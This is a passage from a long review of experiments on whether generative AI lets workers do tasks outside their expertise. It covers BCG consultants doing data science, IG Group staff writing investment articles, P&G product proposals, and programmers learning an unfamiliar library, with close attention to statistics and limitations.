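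All of these experiments were short, and Wiles and colleagues thought longer practice might change their result. The best evidence on longer use comes from people working in their own field. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, published in October 2026, describes a three-month randomised trial with patent attorneys. AI improved the work of both junior and senior lawyers. After 90 days, the senior lawyers who had used it showed better judgment than those who had not, but the juniors showed no average gain in skill. More of the juniors had strong scores, but more also had low ones. Three months of regular use therefore did not reliably improve the skills of less experienced lawyers, and outsiders may also lack the background needed to learn from the AI's work.

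### More confidence in ChatGPT, less accuracy

The BCG consultants also became worse at judging what ChatGPT could do. Before and after the tasks, they estimated how likely GPT-4 was to answer seven questions correctly. The second set included four that it almost always got wrong, such as choosing the best move in tic-tac-toe and splitting a ten-dollar bill among people who had bought items at different prices.

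Both groups were too optimistic about GPT-4 on these four questions. The control group gave it a 65 to 75 percent chance of answering correctly, and the ChatGPT group's estimates were 5 to 10 percentage points higher. The groups had been about equally confident beforehand. The ChatGPT group was clearly more confident than the control group about only one of the three questions that GPT-4 could answer. Three hours of fairly successful work with ChatGPT seem to have increased people's trust in it without teaching them where it fails.

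Overconfidence in AI matters because people working outside their expertise must decide when to check an answer or ask a specialist, but the trial contains little evidence that it harmed the work. Consultants who overrated GPT-4 at the start still gained a lot from it. They gained somewhat less than the others, mainly on statistics, but the difference could be chance. The questions used to measure overconfidence were also puzzles unrelated to data science, so they do not show whether consultants misjudged ChatGPT's ability to do the assigned tasks.

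### Dropouts, grading and the missing project

About half of the consultants assigned to the trial did not finish it. Of the 493 in each group, 260 finished with ChatGPT (53 percent) and 227 finished without it (46 percent). Wiles and colleagues report no significant difference, with a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if only chance were at work) of 0.13. Their figure matches a test of whether the 487 finishers split evenly between the groups. Comparing the two completion rates directly gives a p-value of about 0.04, so ChatGPT probably did affect whether consultants finished.

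Dropouts from the control group could bias the results in either direction. If the group's weakest members gave up, its average score would be too high and the trial would understate the benefit of ChatGPT. If the strongest members left because they were busy, the trial would overstate it. The researchers calculated the largest and smallest possible effects under extreme assumptions about the extra people who stayed in the ChatGPT group. The gain was 47 to 56 points on coding, 19 to 20 on statistics, and 16 to 20 on prediction, so dropouts are unlikely to explain the improvement.

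The trial's recruitment and incentives make it harder to say how a typical consultant would perform. All participants had volunteered, and about 31 percent of those who finished were proficient coders, compared with about 21 percent of those who started but dropped out. Taking part also counted in the firm's staff reviews, and the researchers promised to report the top half of performers to their career advisers. An ordinary consultant with less interest in the task might do worse.

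Another weakness is that GPT-4 Turbo, a model closely related to the one in the trial, graded the parts that had no simple right or wrong answer, such as written explanations in the statistics task. A data scientist checked this method, but Wiles and colleagues do not report how often the model's grades agreed with a person's. If GPT-4 Turbo gave higher grades to text like its own, it would have raised the ChatGPT group's scores relative to both the control group and the data scientists. The multiple-choice answers and the prediction errors do not have this problem.

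The most important limitation is that no participant did a complete data-science project. In the coding task, where ChatGPT helped most, the instructions already specified many choices that a specialist would normally make, such as what to do with a duplicate record. In a real project, the marketer with her customer file would have to turn a vague question into a precise one, decide whether her data were sufficient to answer it, and notice when a result made no sense. The trial also left out advanced methods such as deep learning, which uses large neural networks.

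The researchers also did not measure the time and skill needed to check whether the work was correct. They suggest that teams include someone with a deep understanding of data science to oversee and evaluate less technical colleagues' work, but the trial did not record how long that would take. ChatGPT saved consultants about nine minutes on the coding task, and a data scientist could easily spend longer than that looking for the mistake that put the wrong five customers on the list.

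## Marketers and technologists writing a specialist's article

All the outsiders in the BCG trial were management consultants, so Wiles and colleagues could not test whether AI helps outsiders from some occupations more than others. Vendraminelli and colleagues were able to test this in 2024, when they asked 78 employees of IG Group, a British financial technology firm, to plan and write an article about investing for the company's website.

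The specialists among the participants were 12 web analysts, who write these articles as part of their job. The adjacent outsiders were 26 marketing specialists in the same department, who knew roughly what the analysts did but had no experience writing articles. The distant outsiders were 40 technology specialists, mostly software engineers and data scientists, who had no background in marketing or writing.

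Participants first planned the article by choosing its structure, headings, keywords and main points, and then wrote it. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to use an AI tool that IG had built for its own staff, and the rest worked without AI. Vendraminelli and colleagues do not name the tool's language model in their abstract, but the model cannot be newer than 2024. IG executives graded the plans and the articles from 1 to 5, and the researchers interviewed participants before and after the writing.

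### Plans improved for everyone, articles did not

Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) gives these average grades:

| Task | Web analysts | Marketing specialists | Technology specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning without AI | 3.82 | 3.04 | 3.02 |
| Planning with AI | 4.12 | 4.18 | 4.05 |
| Writing without AI | highest of the three, no figure given | no figure given | 3.42 (disputed) |
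| Writing with AI | 3.96 | 3.92 | 3.38 (disputed) |

AI raised the planning grade by 0.30 points for the analysts, 1.14 for the marketers and 1.03 for the technologists. The marketers and technologists scored about 0.8 points below the analysts when nobody had AI, but with AI they matched the analysts who also had it and outscored those who did not.

In writing, the marketers with AI scored 0.04 points lower than the analysts with AI. The technologists with AI scored at least half a point lower than both groups, and about the same as technologists without AI.

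Published accounts differ on the technologists' grades. Harvard Business Review reports 3.38 with AI and 3.42 without, while Rand (2026), in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, reports 3.42 with AI. One of them has probably swapped the figures. Rand also puts the technologists 0.5 points, or about 13 percent, behind the other groups. This fits 3.42 slightly better than 3.38, but it is weak evidence because Rand may have calculated the gap from the same 3.42. The discrepancy matters little in practice, because the two grades are only 0.04 points apart on a five-point scale.

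A more serious gap is that neither account gives the analysts' or the marketers' grades for writing without AI. Marketers with AI can write about as well as analysts with AI, but the marketers' 3.92 could be a large improvement over their unaided writing or only a small one.

### Much faster, and no better

Rand reports that planning took 63 minutes on average without AI and 23 with it, and that writing took 87 minutes without AI and 22 with it. In total, AI cut the job from two and a half hours to 45 minutes.

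These times are averages across all three groups, so they do not directly show the technologists' savings. But technologists were just over half of the participants, so if AI had saved them no time on the writing, the analysts and marketers would have had to save more than two hours each to produce the overall average (assuming that similar shares of each group had AI). That is hard to believe when the task took 87 minutes on average. The technologists almost certainly wrote much faster with AI, but their articles were no better.

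If IG could publish an article graded 3.4 as it was, the firm got the same article for much less work. If an analyst had to rewrite it first, the analyst's time would reduce the saving. A later section uses these times to calculate by how much.

### What the technologists did with the draft

Vendraminelli and colleagues attribute the results to knowledge distance. They use the term "GenAI wall" for the point at which AI can no longer meaningfully narrow the gap between specialists and outsiders. That point depends on the task as well as the distance. One participant compared planning to imagining a marathon and writing to running it. A plan follows a template, and an outsider only has to recognise whether a suggested topic or heading is good enough. An article requires many small decisions about tone, emphasis and what readers want, which people learn to make mostly by experience.

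Most of the evidence for this explanation comes from the interviews, which Iavor Bojinov, one of the researchers, described in an article with the investor François Candelon. *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) reports that the analysts and marketers both thought about attracting particular readers and turning them into customers. The technologists treated the article as technical documentation, which should be short and direct. They removed what they saw as "marketing spin", cut articles below the length that does best in search engines, and deleted calls to action, such as invitations to open an account. Others added things without knowing why, including a data scientist who said, "I added random stuff to make it more 'marketing'."

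The marketers could judge the draft even though they had never written such articles. Olga Pirog, who led IG's work on data and AI, told Harvard Business Review that they knew what good content looked like and that AI gave them the hands-on skill they lacked.

The planning grades support part of this account. Technologists with AI planned almost as well as the analysts, so poor plans are unlikely to explain their weaker articles. Surprisingly, though, the marketers without AI planned no better than the technologists without it (3.04 against 3.02), even though marketers worked alongside the analysts and supposedly had much closer knowledge. Edward McFowland, another of the researchers, told Rand that planning suits technologists because they are used to structured thinking. That might have made up for their lack of marketing knowledge, but the explanation came after the results were known.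 How close two occupations are seems to vary from one part of a job to another.

The accounts also describe two ways of failing: copying the AI's draft and deleting its useful parts. Harvard Business Review reports that many technologists simply copied and pasted the AI's text, as Ma and colleagues also saw novices do with a data-analysis agent. Bojinov similarly told Charter, a publication about the future of work, that people outside their field "are just performing at the baseline of the model". A technologist who only pastes should get the grade the AI's draft deserves, and one who deletes the useful parts should get a lower grade.

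A grade for the AI's unedited drafts would show which failure mattered more, but none of these accounts includes one. If the drafts alone would have earned 3.9, the technologists' changes lowered their grade by half a point, and IG should tell them to leave the text alone. If the drafts would have earned 3.4, the technologists did little harm, and the analysts and marketers raised the grade by half a point by editing. In that case, technologists would need a better model or an editor.

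The planning result is uncertain in the same way. All three groups with AI scored close to 4.1, as we would expect if everyone had handed in much the same AI-written outline. The AI may have done the planning for the outsiders rather than helped them do it.

Evidence from scientific writing suggests that knowledge of a field changes how people edit an AI's draft. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025) paid researchers to revise abstracts (the summaries at the top of scientific papers) for an imaginary conference. Some of the abstracts were human-written and others AI-generated. When the researchers did not know the source, they changed the AI-generated abstracts less and found them easier to read, but those with a PhD edited the AI's text more extensively. Reviewers were about equally likely to accept abstracts from either source, and the AI-generated ones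 needed little revision to reach that level. Light editing is therefore not always a mistake, but whether it is enough depends on the quality of the draft, which an outsider has trouble judging.

### What 78 people can show

Candelon and Bojinov write that, with AI, the outsiders' plans were "statistically indistinguishable" from the specialists'. As with the early claim that BCG's consultants equalled its data scientists at coding, this means only that the researchers did not detect a difference. With so few people, they could have missed a large one. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) point out in *Replication of null results* that researchers can nearly always "confirm" a finding of no effect by repeating the study with a small enough sample.

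A rough calculation shows how uncertain the comparison at IG is. Suppose that half of each group used AI and that individual grades had a standard deviation of half a point. Then 6 analysts and 13 marketers would have written with AI. The observed gap between them was 0.04 points, but the 95 percent confidence interval would run from the marketers scoring about 0.5 points higher to about 0.6 points lower. The true gap could therefore be about as large as the one between the analysts and the technologists.

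*Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) recommends an *equivalence test* as one remedy. The researcher first decides what difference would be too small to matter, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. If IG cared only about differences of at least a quarter of a point, it would need about 45 analysts and 45 marketers, all using AI, to show that the two groups were equivalent, assuming the same spread of grades and the same observed gap. The experiment had 12 analysts in total.

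The claim that AI did nothing for the technologists' writing also calls for caution. With about 20 technologists in each group, the researchers could have missed an improvement or decline of about 0.3 points. The gap between technologists and marketers who both had AI is more certain, because it is at least half a point and these were the two larger groups. Charter describes that gap as significant.

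That result comes from one firm and one kind of article. The marketers shared a department with the analysts, so they may have known the house style and the website's readers. Marketers from another company might have done worse. The grades also reflect what IG's executives wanted from an article, not how many people read it or opened an account. Rand reports that the graders looked at clarity and competent writing, so it is unclear how many points an article lost for lacking a call to action.

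Charter asks whether the pattern would hold if engineers, product managers and marketers each built a new product feature with AI. The engineers would be the specialists, and the marketers might hit a wall. Candelon and Bojinov expect the wall to move, and it may already have moved since 2024. If a stronger model's drafts need no editing, outsiders can skip the part of the job the technologists failed at.

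### Knowing the subject or knowing the AI

Candelon and Bojinov reject poor AI skills as an explanation for the technologists' results, writing that the technologists were highly capable with AI tools and lacked only the basics of marketing. But an experiment at Texas A&M University found that skill with AI mattered more than knowledge of the subject.

In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) asked 179 students, most of them engineering undergraduates, to spend at least three hours a day for three days teaching themselves how large language models work. The researchers randomly assigned some to use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the others to use textbooks, videos, classmates or anything else except language models. All the students took a 15-question test beforehand. Those who stayed to the end took a 28-question exam and could bring one page of notes.

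The ChatGPT group earned 56 percent of the available points and the other group 48 percent. "AI Interaction Competence" predicted who gained more from ChatGPT, but university grades and scores on the first test did not. Anand and Idan define this competence as the ability to write precise prompts, check and filter the answers, and refine them over several rounds. Students who knew little about the subject gained more than the others if they were good at this, and much less if they were not.

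If the same were true at IG, a technologist who was good at questioning and checking the AI should have been able to write as well as a marketer. But the Texas students took an exam on what they had learned, whereas the IG employees handed in work they had produced with the AI. ChatGPT can explain a topic well to someone who still couldn't judge a professional article about it.

The students were also much more alike than the employees. Nearly all were engineers learning a technical subject, so few were distant outsiders like a software developer writing marketing copy. Anand and Idan found no clear extra benefit from ChatGPT among the students who started with the least knowledge. They suggest that these students did not know what to ask or how to recognise a misleading answer, which is close to Vendraminelli and colleagues' explanation for the wall. This analysis was exploratory, so the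 finding is tentative.

Anand and Idan's main result on prior knowledge is that they did not detect an effect (p = 0.2), which is not evidence that there was none. The claim that marketers equalled analysts has the same weakness.

It is also unclear how they measured competence with AI. In one place they list it among the things students assessed about themselves in a survey, but elsewhere they write that students did not assess it and that it was inferred from the students' behaviour. The difference matters because a student's opinion of her own prompting is much weaker evidence than a record of her prompts.

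Twenty students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and 9 dropped out of the group with it, so the students who remained in the two groups may no longer have been comparable. Anand and Idan analysed only those who finished, which doesn't protect their estimates from this problem, although they argue that it does.

Even if their result is right, the two explanations overlap, because Anand and Idan's definition of competence includes checking and filtering an answer, which requires some knowledge of the subject. The technologists who deleted the calls to action were filtering the AI's output, but they applied the standards of technical documentation.

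In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) tried to separate people's ability to work alone from their ability to work with AI by estimating both statistically for each person. They analysed the answers of 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The participants first worked alone and then with either GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, or Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model from Meta.

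People's ability to work alone and their ability to work with AI were related, but far from identical. The highest estimated correlation was 0.64 (1 would mean that one perfectly predicted the other). People who were weak alone gained the most from AI, which partly made up for what they could not do themselves. People who were good at working with AI also gained more, and they tended to be better at inferring what the AI knew. Both patterns can hold at once, which may be why some researchers find that AI narrows differences in skill while others find that it widens them.

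These questions each had one correct answer, though, and being good at physics problems is not the same as knowing a profession. Riedl and Weidmann also analysed an older experiment, in which people received an AI's advice and explanation but could not ask it anything. On every question the AI got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people working alone. A technologist who pastes in a draft without discussing it with the AI is in a similar position.

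Skill with AI also mattered in a German experiment. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) studied 673 final-year IT apprentices and gave a randomly chosen group access to AI, both for tasks within their curriculum and for tasks deliberately beyond it. AI raised productivity by 26 to 31 percentage points on the tasks beyond their training, and the gains were generally larger among apprentices who knew more about AI. But all of the tasks belonged to the apprentices' own occupation, so even the unfamiliar ones were probably not very far from what they knew, and the result fits either explanation.

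Skill with AI may depend partly on what people already know. In the Argentine experiment on a business problem, Cruces and colleagues read the participants' chats with the assistant and found that the more-educated participants used it somewhat better, for example by giving more detailed prompts and organising the work more clearly. Training people only to write prompts might therefore achieve less than Anand and Idan hope.

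A firm could test the two explanations by teaching some technologists the basics of marketing and others how to question and check an AI, then comparing their articles. Anand and Idan tried something similar to the first kind of training by giving some students who knew little about language models a roadmap of which topics to study and in what order. These students earned 45 percent on the exam, compared with 38 percent for similar students who had only ChatGPT. Others studied for an extra hour a day and earned 37 percent.

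The roadmap's effect could still be due to chance, since its p-value was between 0.05 and 0.10. The roadmap seemed to help most where skill with AI was weakest, which suggests that a little subject knowledge can partly make up for weak AI skills. At IG, the equivalent would be a page explaining how long an article should be, what its readers want and why the calls to action should stay. Pirog now favours this kind of training, which teaches people what makes an article good before they have written hundreds of them.

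## Product developers crossing between research and commerce

A worker who lacks the knowledge for a job can often do it with a colleague who has that knowledge. An experiment at Procter & Gamble (P&G), the maker of Pampers and Gillette, compared this kind of help with help from GPT-4. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Charles Ayoubi and colleagues ran it between May and July 2024 and published the results in *Organization Science* in June 2026 as *The Cybernetic Teammate*. The 791 participants worked either in research and development (R&D), as scientists and engineers, or in commercial jobs such as marketing. On average, they had been at P&G for more than ten years.

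### Alone or in a pair, with or without AI

The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in a pair, with or without GPT-4 (GPT-4o in the July workshop). Each pair had one R&D employee and one commercial employee, who met online. Before the task, everyone reviewed P&G's standard questions for this sort of work. The groups with AI also got an hour of training and a set of suggested prompts.

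In a one-day workshop, participants worked on a real problem from their own business unit (baby care, feminine care, grooming or oral care). *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier working paper, lists the problems with the brand names removed. One unit wanted to persuade people who had never tried a certain form of product to add it to their routine. Another wanted to make a brand's range easier to understand in the shop. Participants came up with five ideas, chose one, and wrote a proposal explaining it, the reasons for it, and the work and resources it would need.

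Twenty-two business and engineering students or recent graduates scored the 550 proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing how the participants had worked. Each proposal received about three scores. In their registered plan for the experiment, *Generative AI & TeamWork* (2024), Ayoubi, Dell'Acqua and Lakhani had intended to use P&G employees trained by the heads of the business units. Those employees would have known the products better. The graders often disagreed, and the correlation between two graders' scores for the same proposal was only about 0.2. Random disagreement does not favour any group, but it widens the spread of scores, so effects look smaller when measured in standard deviations.

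### One person with AI, or two people without

The table gives quality relative to people who worked alone without AI. (The last two columns follow from the researchers' regression estimates.)

| Way of working | Proposals | Quality, in standard deviations | Average length in words | Share in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | 154 | 0 | 381 | 5.8% |
| Pair, no AI | 115 | +0.24 | 412 | 9.5% |
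| Alone, with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 886 | 7.7% |
| Pair, with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 925 | 15.0% |

All three quality gains are statistically significant, but the differences between them are not, so the experiment does not show that a pair with AI does better on average than one person with AI, or even than a pair without it. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.37 standard deviations means the average person with AI did better than about 64 percent of those working alone without it. The researchers also express this gain as an improvement of about 9.6 percent.

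The researchers conclude that individuals with AI matched pairs without it. This claim has better support than similar ones about the consultants at BCG and the marketers at IG Group, which rested on very small groups. The published standard errors imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.1 standard deviations in favour of the pairs to about 0.35 in favour of the individuals with AI. One person with GPT-4 therefore did at worst slightly less well than two people without it, with half the labour.

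In the working paper, Dell'Acqua and colleagues also report that individuals with AI spent 16.4 percent less time, and pairs with AI 12.7 percent less, than people working alone without it. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, gives the saving as eight to ten minutes in *AI-Team*, a Warwick Business School article. The journal version omits the time results.

AI added 0.37 standard deviations for people working alone but only about 0.15 for pairs. From this difference, the researchers infer that roughly 60 percent of the lone workers' gain came from AI doing what a partner would have done. They call this estimate indicative, and it is very uncertain because the pairs' gain is compatible with no effect.

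Pairs with AI wrote a proposal that ranked in the top tenth 15.0 percent of the time, compared with 5.8 percent for people working alone without AI. Lifshitz describes the pairs as three times as likely to do so, but the ratio is about 2.6. They were about 1.6 times as likely as pairs without AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Staff who seldom develop products

The participants closest to being outsiders were employees for whom product development was not a core part of the job. They were at most partly outsiders, since they worked in the same business units as the other participants and took part in product development, though less often. Lifshitz describes everyone in the experiment as an expert in product development.

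| Quality, in standard deviations | Core task | Not a core task |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone, no AI | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Gain from a partner | +0.31 | +0.02 |
| Gain from AI, alone | +0.43 | +0.32 |
| Gain from both | +0.40 | +0.33 |

Non-core staff working alone gained 0.32 standard deviations from AI but only 0.02 from a human partner, though the second estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from about −0.4 to +0.5. The partners had no more experience of product development than the people they were helping, because the researchers put a pair in the non-core group only if product development was a core task for neither member. The comparison therefore does not show that AI is a better source of missing expertise than an experienced colleague.

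In a fairer comparison, non-core staff working alone with AI scored about as well as pairs without AI that included at least one core developer. This is some evidence that AI can stand in for a more experienced partner.

Ethan Mollick, another of the researchers, goes further in One Useful Thing's *The Cybernetic Teammate*, writing that the less experienced employees did relatively poorly without AI and that AI helped "amateurs act more like experts". But the first row of the table shows almost no difference between core and non-core staff when people worked alone without AI, though with groups of this size the researchers could have missed a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations. The estimated gain from AI was also smaller for non-core staff than for core staff, though that difference could be due to chance.

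AI therefore improved the outsiders' proposals, but there was hardly any gap between outsiders and core developers for it to close. Perhaps people who know the company's products can outline an idea without regularly developing products themselves. Or core developers may have useful knowledge, such as which ideas fail in testing, that student graders could not see in a short proposal.

### Whose knowledge was in the proposals?

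The graders also rated how commercial or technical each proposal was on a scale from 1 to 7. Among people working alone without AI, R&D staff tended to write more technical proposals and commercial staff more commercial ones. With AI, both groups wrote a similar mix.

AI may have enabled chemists to reason about shoppers and marketers to reason about materials. Or GPT-4 may have written much of the text for both, and may tend to cover both technical and commercial points whoever is asking. P&G gets a more balanced proposal either way. But a marketer who can reason about materials can defend the technical part of her proposal and notice when it is wrong, while one who relied on GPT-4 to write it may not be able to.

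Much of the evidence favours the second explanation. Proposals written with AI were more than twice as long, although people spent less time on them. The researchers also counted the sentences in each proposal that were at least 90 percent similar to the AI's output, excluding sentences that participants had put in their first prompts. Many participants took more than three quarters of their sentences from the AI. Others took none, and the researchers think they used it for brainstorming or checking their ideas.

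Some of the suggested prompts also asked directly for a balance of technical and commercial ideas. One requested five ideas each for improving the product, packaging, brand communication, presentation in shops and value. Anyone who pasted it in would get both kinds of idea without thinking of either. But only 38 percent of the participants with AI used the suggested prompts, so the prompts cannot be the whole explanation.

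The researchers argue that participants meaningfully shaped the AI's suggestions rather than just copying them. Participants whose proposals were entirely AI text had sent an average of 23.9 prompts, compared with 18.7 among everyone who kept any AI text. The researchers also gave GPT-4o the same problems repeatedly, with no further guidance. Proposals written by people with AI resembled one another more than those written without it, but GPT-4o's own answers were far more alike.

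This shows that the participants influenced the text, but not what knowledge they used. A marketer can send 24 prompts asking for something bolder or shorter without understanding the chemistry in the answer. The participants also had market data and phrased the problem in different ways, while GPT-4o received the same bare instructions every time, so its answers would have been more alike in any case.

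The researchers report no quality scores for GPT-4o's own proposals, so it is unclear how much the people using it added to the grade. The experiment also doesn't show whether people retained any gains, because nobody who had used the AI did a second problem without it. Instead, the researchers gave the groups without AI the training and asked them to repeat the task with the AI.

The value of the balance is also unclear. More technical proposals did not score higher or lower, so adding technical content did not by itself help a marketer. The rating of how technical a proposal was did not measure whether its technical claims were correct. Graders found AI-assisted proposals about as feasible as the others, but they judged from the text.

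Pairs without AI did not reliably produce balanced proposals either, although the researchers write in their discussion that these pairs did. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that the pairs' proposals clustered at the technical and commercial ends, probably because one partner dominated. Proposals from pairs with AI formed a single cluster in the middle. The evidence for two clusters is weak, because the statistic used to detect them was 0.564, barely above the usual threshold of about 0.555. If the pattern is real, AI may have given more weight to the quieter partner's field, which would be useful even if neither partner learned anything.

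### Choosing the best of five ideas

A person who understands both fields should be good at recognising a strong idea, so the choice among the five ideas is an indirect test of competence. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50 percent of the time, compared with about 37 percent for the groups with AI and 20 percent for random choice. If all the pairs are counted, chance would produce a gap this large between pairs with and without AI about one time in 25.

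AI users still ended up with better ideas on average, because all five of their ideas tended to be better. Their ideas varied in quality about as much as other people's, so similar quality does not explain why choosing was harder. The researchers suggest that the AI's approval may have made people less critical, or that people understood ideas less well when they hadn't developed them themselves. The experiment did not test either explanation, and some participants may never have asked the AI to help them choose.

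The limit of five ideas removed one of AI's main advantages, its ability to produce many. In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a test without that limit. They gave 148 teams of three a product-design task, with 15 minutes to find ideas, 15 to select and develop them, and 10 to review the result. Some teams had a language model only while finding ideas, and others had the same model only while selecting them.

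Teams with early access to AI had about 20 distinct ideas to choose from, compared with about 4 for teams without AI, and narrowed them to fewer than three. Experts rated their work 0.83 standard deviations above that of teams without AI. Teams with late access showed no detectable gain. In the selection stage, 29 percent of their queries were requests for new ideas, compared with 11 percent among teams that had AI throughout, and they submitted many more proposals without improving the quality.

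The results suggest that AI is most useful when people still have time to compare its ideas and reject most of them. Outsiders can get twenty ideas as easily as specialists can, but they may be worse at choosing among them. However, Huang and colleagues did not compare outsiders with specialists, and a team of three may choose better than one person.

They also found that when a panel of ten language models graded the same work, the grades showed the benefit of having AI but not the drawback of getting it late. The P&G researchers had checked their human grades against AI grades and got consistent results. That check is less reassuring if AI graders tend to miss the effects of people's bad choices.

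### Better proposals, less confidence

After submitting their proposals, participants said whether they expected to rank in the top tenth. AI users were 9.2 percentage points less likely to expect this than people who had worked alone without AI, even though their proposals were better on average. AI users also reported a larger rise in excitement and enthusiasm, so a bad experience probably does not explain their doubt.

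The researchers see a mismatch between how well people did and how well they thought they did. But they had deliberately not told participants about the different groups. Someone with GPT-4 may have assumed that everyone else had it too, and that a good proposal was therefore less likely to stand out. People may also have felt that the proposal was not really theirs.

The BCG consultants trusted GPT-4 more after using it, but a person can trust the tool more and still think less of her own contribution. Low confidence could help an outsider if it led her to ask a specialist for advice, but the P&G participants who worked alone had nobody to ask.

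### Proposals, not products

Graders judged what participants had written, and nobody built or sold anything as part of the experiment. An idea that looks balanced and feasible on paper can still fail when a chemist tries to make it or a shopper sees the price. The researchers write that the best ideas were good enough to enter P&G's real development process, but they could not observe what happened to those ideas afterwards. P&G's own account, *The Future of Collaboration* (2025), mentions no product that came out of the workshop.

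The graders may also have rewarded good presentation. The researchers found that longer proposals did not score higher among people without AI, and that accounting for typing errors hardly changed the results. But the proposals written without AI averaged about 400 words, so they are weak evidence of how graders react to 900 words of fluent AI prose. Nobody told the graders who had used AI, but they could have guessed from the length.

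Longer proposals also take longer to read. At about 240 words a minute, an extra 500 words takes each reader about two minutes, so four or five readers would together spend the eight to ten minutes that the writer saved. The researchers did not measure reading time or how long a specialist would need to check the technical claims in a marketer's proposal.

Both R&D and commercial staff normally contribute to early product ideas at P&G, so participants were adding the other side's point of view to a familiar job. They did not have to do the other side's specialist work, such as running an advertising campaign or formulating a detergent. In this respect the task was closer to planning an article, which the technologists at IG did well with AI, than to writing one.

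Everyone also knew the company's products, customers and way of working, so they could give the AI relevant details and reject suggestions that didn't suit the brand. A software engineer from another industry would lack that knowledge. The employees had little practice with prompting in 2024, and Mollick suggests that the measured gains may be a lower bound because models have since improved. That is plausible for the quality of proposals, but better models don't necessarily improve users' ability to judge them.

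## Programmers working with unfamiliar code

Even professional programmers often work with code they do not know. They may need a new *library* (ready-made code that other programs can use) or have to change a program that other people wrote. They are still doing their own job, so their knowledge distance is much shorter than a marketer's would be. But the distance varies from task to task, which makes programming a good field for testing whether AI helps people more when the work is less familiar.

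AI can plausibly make programmers more productive with unfamiliar code, because it can quickly supply what a newcomer would otherwise have to look up. Some evidence supports this, but AI did not clearly save time in an experiment where programmers used an unfamiliar library.

### Learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. Trio lets a program do several things at once. In one task, participants wrote a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran. In the other, they wrote code to retrieve records and handle missing ones.

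The researchers randomly gave half the participants a chat assistant that ran on GPT-4o. It could see their code and write correct solutions to both tasks if they asked. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and was told to work as fast as possible. They then took a 14-question quiz without AI. It tested their understanding of Trio's concepts and their ability to read code that used it and find errors.

The table combines completion figures from Shen and Tamkin, median times from the software publication Engineer's Codex, and average scores from *How AI Assistance Impacts the Formation of Coding Skills*, a summary of Anthropic's account of the experiment.

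| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | about 19.5 minutes | about 23 minutes |
| Finished the second task | 26 of 26 | 22 of 26 |
| Average quiz score | 50% | 67% |

Chance could easily explain the difference in time (p = 0.39). But the experiment was small, and the time limit cut off four people without AI before they finished, so AI may have saved some time. The AI users also didn't use all the help available. Of the 25 with a screen recording, only 16 asked the assistant to write any code, and some spent up to 11 minutes in total writing questions and waiting for answers.

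The difference in quiz scores is much less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). Shen and Tamkin also give it as 4.15 of 27 points, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to solve them alone, which probably taught them how Trio code fails. The BCG consultants' results were less worrying, since those who had used ChatGPT did about as well on later questions as those who had not.

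Trio was new to the participants, but 38 of the 52 had used asyncio, a better-known library for similar work, and the instructions explained the Trio concepts they needed. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, yet more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. They may already have known too much for AI to save them much time.

An earlier pilot with 20 people supports this explanation. AI users were clearly faster (p = 0.03), and 90 percent of them finished both tasks, compared with 60 percent of those without AI. Recordings showed that people without AI were struggling with ordinary Python syntax, so Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints to the main experiment, where AI users were no longer clearly faster. This suggests that AI saved more time when programmers had more to look up, although the two experiments involved different people and the pilot was very small.

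### Which ways of using AI went with better learning

Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had used the assistant:

| What they did | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
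| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had the AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

In this experiment, the people who had the AI write everything were the fastest, but they finished only two and a half minutes sooner than those who asked about concepts and wrote the code themselves, and they scored 26 percentage points lower on the quiz that tested their understanding.

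These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers to begin with. Only the two people in the last row clearly beat the 67 percent average of the group without AI, so asking for explanations seems to have prevented a loss of learning rather than produced a gain.

The people who relied on the AI to fix and check their code were the slowest and learned the least. They may have asked for so much help because they were already stuck. Still, the result is discouraging for people working outside their own field. In OpenAI's data on cross-occupation use, they asked for explanations less often and for checks slightly more often than people working in their own field.

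Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because a programmer who delegates to an agent has even less reason to think about the problem. They gave the quiz right after the tasks, so they did not measure how much participants remembered weeks later.

### Experienced developers in code they knew

Early in 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied programmers working with code they knew well. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers of large *open-source* projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. On average, each had contributed to the same project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

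The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. For each of 246 tasks, the researchers then decided at random, with even odds, whether the developer could use AI. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic has long since replaced those models, so the size of the effect is out of date.

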